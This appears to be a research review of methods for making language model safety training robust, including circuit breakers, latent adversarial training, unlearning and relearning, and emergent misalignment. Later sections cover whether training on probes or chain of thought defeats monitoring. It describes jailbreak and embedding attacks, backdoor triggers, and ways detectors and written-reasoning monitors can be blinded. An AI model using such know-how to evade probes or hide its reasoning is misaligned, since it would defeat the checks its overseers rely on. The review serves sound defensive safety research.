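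### What the place of the intervention changes

A prompt also works through activations, because it can affect the loss on later text only by changing that text's activations. Grant and colleagues therefore asked whether inoculation prompting is just steering with a different vector. They averaged the shift that the evil prompts caused at each layer and added these averages at every layer during training. The resulting model scored 13.0, compared with 31.6 for the prompts themselves. But the gradients under this steering had an average cosine of 0.43 with those under prompting, lower than the 0.67 for undefended training. A prompt changes each token's activations differently, and a constant vector can't reproduce that. Adding the full shift at every layer may also have compounded it, so a more careful construction might match prompting more closely.

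With the loss held fixed, the location of the intervention did not determine how well a model resisted a new trait. On the evil data, changing the number of prompts or the steering strength made a much larger difference than switching between the matched methods. The location did affect how training changed the model and whether training could undo an existing trait. The most likely reason is that researchers can turn a vector up past the level of the trait in the data. The already evil model's score fell by 8.9 points at ε = 0.5 and by 88.4 points at ε = 9. By contrast, harsher wording did not make prompts more effective when Grant and colleagues tried an aggressive, obscene prompt on a model with a milder evil trait. It worked about as well as the ordinary ones.

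## Which changes survive unfamiliar inputs and further training?

Robustness to unfamiliar inputs and stability under further training are separate properties, and representation-level methods have done well on some tests of each. In the closest comparisons, though, robustness depended heavily on the training examples, and stability depended on the starting weights.

### Two defences from 2024

Zou and colleagues argue that refusal training gives a model an internal state that leads to refusals but leaves intact the states that lead to harmful text, so an attack only has to get past the refusal. They designed circuit breakers to fix this weakness by changing the model's activations on the harmful text itself.

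"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" tested the method on plain harmful requests and on nine kinds of attack that the training had not included. On average, Llama 3 8B complied 38.1% of the time without circuit breakers and 3.8% with them. For Mistral 7B, the average fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, while a Mistral model trained against one of the attacks averaged 31.7%. Scores on ordinary conversation hardly changed.

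Training a model on attacks that make it fail is adversarial training. Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the attack to the activations instead of the prompt. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, first look for a small disturbance δ to the residual stream that makes a harmful answer likely. They then adjust the weights so that the model gives a harmless answer despite the disturbance:

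attack: choose δ to lower −log p(harmful answer | activations + δ)
training: choose weights to lower −log p(harmless answer | activations + δ)

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations only at the prompt tokens, in four layers spread through the network, and the perturbation is removed after training. Both losses depend on output probabilities, so LAT is representation-level only because it intervenes on activations.

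Attacks that supply the opening words of the reply succeeded against Llama 3 8B 48.8% of the time before refusal training, 13.5% after it, and 6.8% after refusal training with latent adversarial training (LAT). The LAT model was also trained with perturbed input embeddings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of perturbing deeper layers.

An experiment on backdoors isolates the effect of latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs a model's activations during training. A backdoor is a hidden trigger phrase that makes a model misbehave. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with known backdoors and trained each with DPO, with or without LAT, on data that didn't contain the trigger. A reward model then scored the harmlessness of the answers to prompts with the trigger. One model's score was −6.95 before training, −1.27 after DPO alone and 2.78 after DPO with LAT. LAT improved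 on DPO alone for all five backdoors. The loss was the same in both cases, so the added robustness to the unseen trigger came from disturbing the activations.

### Later tests of the same defences

Later evaluations found weaknesses in both methods, though some of the results depend on how researchers decide that an answer is harmful. Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, used two automatic judges, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. They attacked Llama 3 8B through its text input and, in a much stronger test, through its embeddings, which an attacker can change only with access to the model's internals. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

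| Defence | Text, HarmBench | Text, StrongREJECT | Embeddings, HarmBench | Embeddings, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 40.0% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8% | 3.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| RepBend | 11.3% | 6.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| Triplet loss | 0% | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Triplet loss with adversarial training | 3.8% | 2.5% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

HarmBench tends to score an answer by its opening words, even if the rest is nonsense. Circuit breakers often make a model start producing nonsense partway through a harmful answer, so the two judges disagree most about models trained with them. The embedding figures also count only the most successful of six attack settings for each of 41 requests, so they are closer to a worst case than to an average.

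RepBend and the triplet loss are successors to circuit breakers. Circuit breakers only require activations on harmful text to leave their original direction. The triplet loss, Simko and colleagues' own method, also draws those activations together:

harmful loss = ReLU(distance to the average new harmful activation − distance to the old activation + margin)

If an activation is 3 units from the new average and 4 from its old position, and the margin is 2, the loss is 1. The loss reaches zero once the activation is at least 2 units closer to the new average than to its old position. A matching loss keeps activations on harmless text near their old values and away from the harmful average. Simko and colleagues also penalise KL divergence on harmless text, so the complete method uses both activations and outputs. The model trained with this method scored 74.3% on grade-school mathematics, compared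 with 75.4% for the original model and 49.1% for RepBend.

They also tested whether the internal change carried over to harmful text with random capital letters or in five other languages. They divided the distance that training had moved the activations on the altered text by the distance on the original text, and took the smallest ratio for each request. These ratios averaged 0.63 for circuit breakers and 0.80 for the triplet loss, where 1 would mean that the defence moved the activations equally far on both versions. The ratios do not measure how often the models would comply.

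Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that such defences fail mainly because their training prompts are too narrow. A model can resist an elaborate attack and still answer the same request when it is put in the past tense or another language. To get more varied prompts, they used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text. They gave it harmful answers and had it write prompts that could have led to them. For each harmful behaviour, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the original model.

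They then trained on these prompts with an existing method, continuous adversarial training, which disturbs the token embeddings and has a loss on outputs. Its loss makes refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely. Hu and colleagues call the combination distributional adversarial training (DAT). The results for Llama 3 8B, with attack success in the first three columns, were:

| Training | Randomly altered requests | Prompts from the diffusion model | Any of five attacks | Harmless requests answered |
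|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| LAT | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Varied prompts without disturbance | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Circuit breakers look best in the last column, but their training data included that test set.

Continuous adversarial training and DAT use the same loss and the same number of weight updates. When the training prompts were changed, the share of behaviours that any attack could elicit fell from 88% to 36%, and from 93% to 18% on Qwen2.5 14B. The number of prompts alone does not explain the gain, because models trained on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour resisted the diffusion prompts 78% of the time, compared with 39% for models trained on the 16 least effective.

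However, DAT's training prompts came from the same kind of generator as the strongest attack, so that attack was more familiar to DAT than to the other models. On Llama 3 8B, the other four attacks each succeeded at most 13% of the time against continuous adversarial training and at most 8% against DAT. Hu and colleagues also did not train circuit breakers or LAT on the varied prompts. Their results show that better training data can make an output loss much more robust, but not that output losses are more robust than losses on activations.

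### The first few tokens of an answer

A second gap in the training data concerns the response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training can keep harmful answers improbable by suppressing only their first few tokens. The probability of a response is a product:

p(response) = p(first token) × p(second token | first) × …

Suppose a harmful answer has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 given the ones before it, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.125. If training lowers only the first token's probability to 0.001, the probability of the whole answer drops to 0.00025. But if an attacker supplies the first token, the other two still have their old combined probability of 0.25.

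The remedy is to add "safety recovery examples" to the training data. Each one contains a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal, so the model learns to refuse even after it has begun to comply. Training still uses the ordinary loss on output tokens. In Llama 2 7B Chat, this training changed the model's probabilities on the later tokens of harmful answers more than the original safety training had.

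"Deep" here refers to the position in the response, not the network layer. Zou and colleagues apply the circuit-breaker loss throughout harmful answers, while standard refusal training shows the model only answers that refuse from the start. Some of the advantage of circuit breakers over refusal training could therefore come from covering more tokens. Token coverage could also explain why BCT, the output-level consistency method, eliminated the extra compliance from supplied openings when its loss covered those openings' tokens.

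### Distance from the training data

The starting model's representations can help predict how far a trained behaviour will spread, even when the training uses only outputs. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code or harmful advice. Before this training, they averaged the starting model's activations over the training prompts. They then measured how far the activations for 822 other prompts were from that average, using 1 minus the cosine similarity.

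After training, the models gave more malicious answers to closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before training. These figures probably overstate how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and picked the layer with the strongest correlation. For three of the four datasets, closer prompts were also more open-ended, which could explain part of the pattern. Open-endedness did not explain the pattern for insecure code.

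The form of the training data also mattered. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote the same content as programming tasks instead of requests for advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. If safety training spreads in a similar way, training on varied prompts would help because fewer new prompts would be far from the training data. This is a conjecture, since they tested only the spread of harmful behaviour.

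### Two models matched to the same outputs

Research on unlearning offers the clearest test of stability. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) compared models that gave nearly the same outputs but started from different weights.

A 100-million-parameter model was trained on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean. An "oracle" with the same architecture was trained on only the English half. The oracle represents ideal unlearning because it never learned Korean.

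Next they trained two students to match the oracle's word probabilities on English and Korean text, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. The loss for both was the KL divergence from the oracle's outputs, and it fell close to zero in each case. On Korean text, the formerly bilingual model now behaved almost like a model that had never seen Korean.

Finally the researchers fine-tuned the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps, or about eight million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best Korean performance at each stage, which represents a determined attempt to recover the ability:

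| Model | Starting weights | Trained on | Relearning Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Random | English text | Slow |
| Bilingual student | English and Korean model | Oracle's outputs | Much faster |
| Fresh student | Random | Oracle's outputs | About as slow as the oracle |

The bilingual student relearned faster at every learning rate.

The experiment gave the same result for arithmetic. A 300-million-parameter model learned all four operations, while its oracle learned only addition and subtraction. After output matching, the student that had previously learned multiplication and division picked them up again quickly, but the fresh student did not pick them up quickly.

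The two students had the same architecture, loss and target, so their starting weights account for the difference in stability. Their outputs were not exactly equal. KL divergence puts little emphasis on unlikely tokens, so the bilingual student may have kept slightly better probabilities for the right Korean words. But that difference would also come from its starting weights.

The fresh student's result lasted even though its training compared only outputs, so a representation-level loss isn't necessary for a lasting result. Matching those outputs isn't sufficient, because the bilingual student also matched them and its result didn't last. Lee and colleagues also tested whether a representation-level loss would be sufficient.

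### Relearning after RMU and other methods

In practice developers have no oracle, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with three real unlearning methods. Two of them act on outputs. Gradient difference raises the usual loss on the unwanted data and lowers it on the rest, while maximum entropy trains the model to give all tokens equal probability on the unwanted data. The third method, RMU, pushes activations towards a random vector.

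All three unlearning methods suppressed the targeted abilities (Korean, and multiplication and division), but the models relearned them quickly, so RMU's loss on activations was not enough to make the change last. The researchers then used each unlearned model as a teacher and trained a randomly initialised student only to match its outputs. The students relearned more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

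In arithmetic, distillation helped least after RMU, probably because RMU had separated the two skills less well and a student can only copy its teacher's behaviour. RMU left accuracy at 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for maximum entropy.

Intervening on activations can still slow relearning without replacing the network. Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to gradient ascent and to RMU while removing hazardous knowledge from Zephyr 7B. They then trained the models repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material, for up to 20 steps. On average, this closed 74.7% of the performance gap between the unlearned and original models without LAT and 59.9% with it, so two examples were enough to undo most of the unlearning even with LAT. For RMU, accuracy on hazardous biology questions after relearning was 50.3% without LAT and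 43.0% with it, where guessing would give 25%.

### Partly resetting the weights

Training a fresh student costs nearly as much as training a model from the beginning. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model instead of starting over. Every weight becomes

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + αβ × random number

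α sets how much of the old weight to remove, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a random number of 0.2 give a new weight of 0.2 + 0.012 = 0.212. Most of the damage in this example comes from shrinking the weight, and Lee and colleagues found that α mattered much more than β. They then train the damaged model to match the outputs of the undamaged unlearned model.

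Damaging the model more made relearning slower, but repairing it took more compute. For Korean, even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, and robustness rose roughly in line with compute. For arithmetic, the benefit was substantial only at α = 0.55 and above. At the strongest settings, UNDO was about as resistant to relearning as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering would need labels for all of it.

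UNDO outlasted RepNoise and sharpness-aware minimisation, two methods designed to resist relearning, which both lost much of their effect under longer relearning. RepNoise adds noise to the model's representations of the unwanted data. Sharpness-aware minimisation steers training towards weights where small changes have little effect on the model's outputs.

The results were weaker on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. Lee and colleagues used UNDO to remove its hazardous knowledge about biology and cyberattacks, then tested it with seven relearning strategies. UNDO slowed relearning, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88 percentage points on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. They think the repair stage was too short, since it used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

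### What fast relearning shows

Fast relearning does not prove that a network kept all of its old knowledge. The two-weight networks with equal outputs had no hidden knowledge, yet they learned at different speeds because their gradients differed in size. Trying ten learning rates reduces this problem, since a higher rate lets a network with small gradients take larger steps. But the bilingual student may have kept only general features, such as ways of grouping Korean characters, which could speed up relearning without amounting to knowledge of the language.

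The main experiments also used models far smaller than those used in practice, and stopped relearning after 500 steps. With enough Korean text, even the oracle would learn Korean. Stability therefore means how much data and computing power it takes to reverse a change.

Unlearning experiments test whether an unwanted ability stays removed, but alignment also requires wanted behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, to persist. A student model trained from scratch can lack an ability because its teacher never demonstrated it, but this does not mean that a refusal habit copied from the same teacher would survive fine-tuning.

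### Why a narrow change may not last

Further training can also broaden a behaviour that developers have kept narrow. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues tried to train a chat model to give bad medical advice without becoming generally misaligned. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and about 40% of general ones. Adding enough good advice on other subjects to stop the general misalignment also reduced bad medical advice to less than 5% of the model's medical answers.

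A KL penalty on non-medical subjects worked better. With it, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions. Both the narrow solution and the general one fit the training data, so the researchers asked why training without the penalty leads to the general one.

They compared the solutions on two measures. One was efficiency, the ability to reach a low loss with a small change to the model. They measured it by scaling the learned change up and down and recording the loss at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change.

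Stability, in their sense, is how slowly the loss rises when they add noise to the learned change. They replaced the change x with

√(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

where y is random and perpendicular to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, 0.8 of the original change remains. The narrow solution's loss always rose faster. This test concerns noise rather than further training, but they also removed the KL penalty from narrowly misaligned models and continued training on the medical data. The models became generally misaligned.

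The results were the same for a trained steering vector, which changes activations directly, and for LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, which change weights. So whether training changed activations or weights did not determine which solution was more stable.

In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers offers a possible explanation. A narrow model needs an internal test for whether the subject is medical, and cross-entropy punishes rare failures of this test severely. Suppose the general solution always gives the training answer a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.22. The narrow solution gives it 0.9 in 95% of cases and 0.001 in the other 5%, when it fails to recognise the subject. Its average loss is

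0.95 × 0.11 + 0.05 × 6.91 ≈ 0.45

which is twice as high, even though the narrow solution does better on most examples. Another commenter objects that models are very good at recognising medical questions, and could treat doubtful cases as medical. The researcher presents the idea as a possibility and not as an established cause.

A "general" solution can spread well beyond its training subject and still depend on the data that produced it. The same team had found in earlier work that models trained on different kinds of harmful advice shared a misalignment direction. Li, Dai and colleagues confirmed this for similar datasets but not for all. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model increased misalignment.

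### Safety behaviour hidden by further training

Developers often train a finished chat model further to improve its reasoning or its knowledge of a field, but this tends to make the model less safe. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue that this training masks safety mechanisms without removing them.

Their first evidence comes from prompts. Two reasoning models, based on Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, gave harmful answers to 33% and 45% of the requests in one test. Adding examples of refusals to the prompt lowered these rates to 17% and 23%, so the models could still refuse more often than they normally did. The added examples also lowered each model's accuracy in mathematics by 11 percentage points.

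The researchers then looked for weights that mattered for reasoning but not for safety. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the typical strength of its input, and selected those that ranked in the top 40% on reasoning problems but outside the top 30% on safety data. Removing these weights made both models much safer, while removing a random 20% of weights did not. This suggests strong reasoning activity had been suppressing the safe responses.

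Their repair method, SafeReAct, uses the model with the removed weights as a teacher. On harmful prompts, it trains LoRA additions to reproduce the teacher's activations, which the researchers record with a safety reminder added to the prompt. A second loss keeps activations on ordinary reasoning problems close to those of the unmodified model. They compared it with circuit breakers and with SafeChain, which fine-tunes a model on about 50,000 safe responses using an ordinary output loss. Each cell gives the share of harmful answers, followed by accuracy on grade-school mathematics:

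| Training | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | OpenThinker 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% / 88% | 45% / 92% | 43% / 93% |
| Circuit breakers | 2% / 85% | 47% / 92% | 41% / 85% |
| SafeChain | 27% / 63% | 8% / 71% | 9% / 79% |
| SafeReAct | 0% / 87% | 1% / 91% | 0% / 91% |

Circuit breakers and SafeReAct both compute their losses on activations, but circuit breakers failed on two of these three models, while SafeReAct worked on all of them. The target of the loss appears to matter more than the use of activations. Circuit breakers push activations away from harmful text that other models wrote, whereas SafeReAct moves them towards states that the model itself can already produce.

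An output loss may still be able to restore safety, despite SafeChain's weaker results. SafeChain's training responses came from another model, and it took more than ten times the resources to train that SafeReAct did. A fairer test would fine-tune the reasoning model on answers from SafeReAct's teacher, using an output loss and SafeReAct's prompts. The researchers chose how many weights to remove by checking the teacher's safety on the test set in the table, so that set was not entirely new to the method. However, SafeReAct's rates were also 1% or lower on a different set of harmful requests.

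The claim that the original safety mechanisms survived is strongest for OpenThinker, whose developers started from a chat model with safety training. The Llama and Qwen reasoning models started from models without such alignment, so their hidden tendency to refuse may have come from elsewhere, such as pretraining or the reasoning data. SafeReAct also worked on a medical model, reducing harmful answers from 66% to 6%, though medical accuracy fell from 77% to 74%. It worked on a financial model built on an aligned version of Llama as well.

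All of these tests took place directly after the repair. Li, Si and colleagues did not fine-tune the repaired models again, so it is unknown whether the restored behaviour would survive another round of reasoning training.

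## Why do researchers treat training on internal signals as a special case?

SafeReAct trains a model to reproduce chosen activations. Li, Si and colleagues judged the result by the model's answers, which their training loss did not use. If they had checked the same activations, they would have learned little from a good match, because the model had been trained to produce it. Some safety researchers consider this problem so serious that they want developers to keep internal measurements out of training altogether.

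### A test that training has already used

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned ones that the detector misses. In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned this argument into a rule, which Steven Byrnes quotes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). In the rule, a model produces an output X by some method M, and researchers study M with an interpretability technique T. Mowshowitz wants developers to train only on X, because they use T to find out whether the model is misbehaving. Mowshowitz calls training on T "the most forbidden technique".

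A small calculation shows what developers stand to lose. Suppose that half of all candidate models are deceptive, and that a probe flags 90% of the deceptive ones and 10% of the honest ones. The chance that a model is honest, given that it passes, is

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%

Now suppose developers train every candidate until it passes. Passing no longer separates honest models from the others, so the developers learn nothing from it. The training may well have made more of the models honest, but the developers need a different test to find out.

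Neel Nanda replied in February 2026, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, that in all training, developers pick a proxy for good behaviour and push the model to score well on it. By convention, developers may apply this pressure to behaviour but not to written reasoning, and hardly anyone applies it to activations. Nanda sees "no fundamental reason" to allow training on behaviour but forbid it on internals. Whether the two differ depends on facts that nobody has yet established, such as whether a probe fitted after training would still work.

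Nanda also doubts that interpretability is much of a test yet. Nanda doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and Anthropic has only recently begun to mention interpretability in the reports it publishes with new models. But internal signals could help developers specify things that outputs don't reveal, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was in training. Nanda expects these signals to work best when the training data allows both a good solution and a bad one, and the signal only has to steer the model towards the good one, as in concept ablation fine-tuning.

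A commenter on the article answered that the real issue is having a held-out detector, meaning one that training never touches. Activations produce the model's reasoning, which shapes its answer. Developers who train only on answers can still check the reasoning and activations for signs of trouble. If they also train on the activations and the signs disappear, they have no earlier stage to check. The commenter also expected companies to adopt any useful technique until someone proved it harmful, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

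Nanda responded that "held-out detector" covers many tools. If one kind of probe fails, another kind, or a probe for a different concept, may still work. This weakens the claim that activations are a single last check that developers either preserve or lose, but it doesn't show that the remaining tools would catch what the failed one used to catch.

### Through the probe, or through the reward

The debate also concerns how the signal enters training. If developers add λs to the loss, where s = w·h is a probe's score for an unwanted trait, the probe's direction w enters the gradient for the weights θ:

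λ · w · ∂h/∂θ

In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes a response y with probability p(y) and receives a reward R(y), which is higher when the score is lower. The expected reward is the sum of p(y)R(y) over all responses. By the product rule, its gradient has two parts:

Σ R(y) · ∂p(y)/∂θ + Σ p(y) · ∂R(y)/∂θ

The first part of the gradient makes well-rewarded responses more likely. Standard policy-gradient algorithms estimate only this part, by averaging R(y) · ∂log p(y)/∂θ over sampled responses. The second part is the derivative through the probe, which these algorithms omit because they treat the reward as a constant. If a frozen copy of the model supplies the activations, as in Features as Rewards, the second part is zero anyway.

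The update still changes the activations. Let the two-weight network choose between responses A and B, with probability σ(y) for A. At the starting output of 2, A has a probability of 88%. Suppose the probe's score earns B a reward of 1 and A nothing. When the network samples B, a policy-gradient step of size 0.1 gives

w₁ = 1 − 0.1 × 0.88 × 2 ≈ 0.82
w₂ = 2 − 0.1 × 0.88 × 1 ≈ 1.91

The hidden value h falls from 1 to 0.82, and B's probability rises from 12% to 17%. The probe contributed only the number 1. A direct penalty on h, with λ = 1, would have lowered w₁ to 0.9 and left w₂ unchanged. If w₂ had started at −2, the penalty would still have lowered h, but rewarding B would have raised it, because a higher h would then have made B more likely.

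People disagree about whether a reward or a direct penalty is safer for the probe. Nanda worries less about the reward, and points out that developers have long trained on reward models, which are close to being probes, without obvious harm to interpretability. Another commenter expects rewards to affect a wider range of probes than a direct penalty would, but neither offers an experiment that settles the question.

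### Rewards that cannot rewrite beliefs

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about ordinary language models, but thinks a different design could avoid the most obvious form of the problem. Byrnes's example is human compassion, which people feel for a friend they believe is suffering even when they can't see the friend. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system reads beliefs, so it already does a kind of training on internal signals.

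In Byrnes's simplified model, beliefs and desires sit in separate parts of the brain and learn in different ways. Beliefs change when predictions turn out wrong. Desires assign a value to each thought or plan, roughly as a linear function of the beliefs involved, and they change in response to reward. Reward can therefore change how much a person wants something, but it can't directly change their beliefs. A language model uses one set of weights for both, so any gradient from the reward can change the representations that the probe reads.

 

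In a correction added on 13 February 2026, Byrnes notes that the reward still selects among plans the system already has, so if a plan that escapes the detector arises by chance, the reward can strengthen it. The separation only prevents the reward from building that plan directly. Human social instincts have a similar design and are far from reliable. Byrnes presents the idea as worth studying, not as a solution.

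One commenter suggested using gradient routing, which blocks chosen gradients during backpropagation, so that updates from an internal signal would reach only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter noted that nobody knows whether a language model has such weights, or how to create them without making the model less capable.

### Training against toxicity probes

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried both routes on a small scale. They asked Gemma 3 1B, before any alignment training, to respond to toxic online comments. A separate text classifier labelled the responses, and the researchers fitted linear probes to predict the labels from the average activations at layer 20.

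Their first method was DPO. The untrained model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and the probe picked the least toxic as preferred and the most toxic as rejected. No gradient passed through the probe. For comparison, they also let the text classifier pick the pairs. Their second method was supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments with the loss

next-token loss + λ × probe's estimated probability of toxicity

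Here the gradient did pass through the probe, whose own weights stayed fixed.

They measured how well probes worked afterwards by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random toxic example above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Some probes had taken part in training, others had not, and a third group was new, fitted to the trained model's activations:

| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
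|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The starting model gave toxic responses 22–23% of the time. DPO reduced that rate with either kind of scoring. The penalty barely limited the increase from fine-tuning on toxic text. The probes kept most of their accuracy in both cases. Surprisingly, they were least accurate after DPO with the text classifier, which used no internal signal.

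Wehner and Fritz suggest that probe-based DPO creates pressure for the model to keep the features that distinguish the two responses. This explanation is incomplete, because the DPO loss uses only the text of the pairs, however they were chosen. The experiment is also a mild test of Yudkowsky's worry, because the probe scored the responses before training began and nothing the model learned could change those scores. In reinforcement learning, the probe would keep scoring new responses during training.

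The numbers are also noisy. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the gap between 38% and 35% is three responses. AUC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it would stay the same if every score fell by the same amount, but an alarm with a fixed threshold would go off less often until someone reset it. The researchers also couldn't tell whether DPO had removed toxic processing or only toxic words.

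### Written reasoning

Chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, is hard to classify as either internal or output. Training on a loss or reward computed from this text is output-level by definition, but researchers also read the text as evidence of how the model reached its answer, and many want to keep it out of training.

The reason is that a model can use its own text as working memory. In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic expresses little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning is complete. It claims only that long step-by-step thinking about a topic would probably show in the text, because any reasoning left out must fit within the network's forward passes. Replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance on mathematics problems, which suggests that the wording carried no hidden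 content in those cases.

Even a reward that ignores the reasoning changes it. The probability of a full response is

p(reasoning) × p(answer | reasoning)

so the policy gradient for a reward R on the answer is

R × [∂log p(reasoning)/∂θ + ∂log p(answer | reasoning)/∂θ]

The first term adjusts the probability of the reasoning tokens according to how well the answer scored. So when researchers keep the chain of thought "out of training", they only exclude it from what the reward assesses, and the update still changes it.

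The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) recommended that developers, all else equal, avoid training reasoning to "look nice". Developers have not always avoided this. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code see the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved computer use, office work and some science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic does not know how much it changed the models' reasoning.

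*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists two earlier incidents. One was a smaller error in Opus 4.6, and the other involved Opus 4, when Anthropic seems to have had no clear policy. Redwood argues that inspecting 100 random reward inputs would probably have exposed the larger error. At a rate of 8%, a sample of that size would miss the error only about once in 4,000 tries. The same inspection would have found the smaller error at most about 1% of the time, because it affected under 0.01% of samples.

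The article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI then disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning during part of several models' training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's evidence that this did little harm. Access to the reasoning had no measurable effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how easily monitors could follow the models' reasoning stayed roughly constant. The reviewer concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for either measurement to detect, which could still matter in a very large training run.

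Both Redwood articles argue that accidents may not be the main influence on written reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, largely because they don't sharply separate reasoning from answers, so training on their answers also affects their reasoning. The review adds that models may pick up habits from training on older models' outputs.

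In September 2026 the debate turned to OpenAI's Astra, which appeared to do less of its reasoning in text. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that Greenblatt called the model's apparent ability to solve hard competition problems without written steps "extremely concerning". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned against "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". In a 2025 paper, he and his co-authors had asked developers to measure and report how well others can monitor their models' reasoning. When a model needs fewer written steps, there is less reasoning for others to monitor, whether or not anyone has trained on it.

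### Internal, or held out?

Sorting the examples by what the signal reads and whether training uses it separates two questions that the debate often merges:

| Signal reads | Used in training | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Ratings of answers in RLHF | Chain of thought shielded from the reward |
| Activations | Wehner and Fritz's probe penalty | Probes kept aside or fitted afterwards |

The objection that training on a signal removes an independent test applies to the whole first column. Anthropic's practice follows the same division. It keeps its monitors and alignment audits out of training, including those that examine only behaviour, and compares them to a machine learning test set. When one of them reveals a problem, staff build a separate, simple evaluation to develop a fix, and draw the training data for the fix from a third source. For checking a model, then, the practical distinction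 is whether training has already used the signal.

That distinction is a matter of degree. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitors influence training indirectly, because it acts on their results, and that repeatedly adjusting a model against an evaluation can have much the same effect as training on that evaluation. A signal can also lose accuracy even when it is held out of training, as happened to the probes after DPO with the text classifier.

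Activations are still a special case because developers who train on them must rely on other measurements of the same activations, whereas those who train on answers can still consult the reasoning and the activations. It is hard to judge how independent those other measurements are. Wehner and Fritz's probes pointed in fairly different directions, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, but they all read the same layer and learned from the same classifier's labels. Any mistake in those labels could therefore affect the held-out probes as much as the ones used in training.
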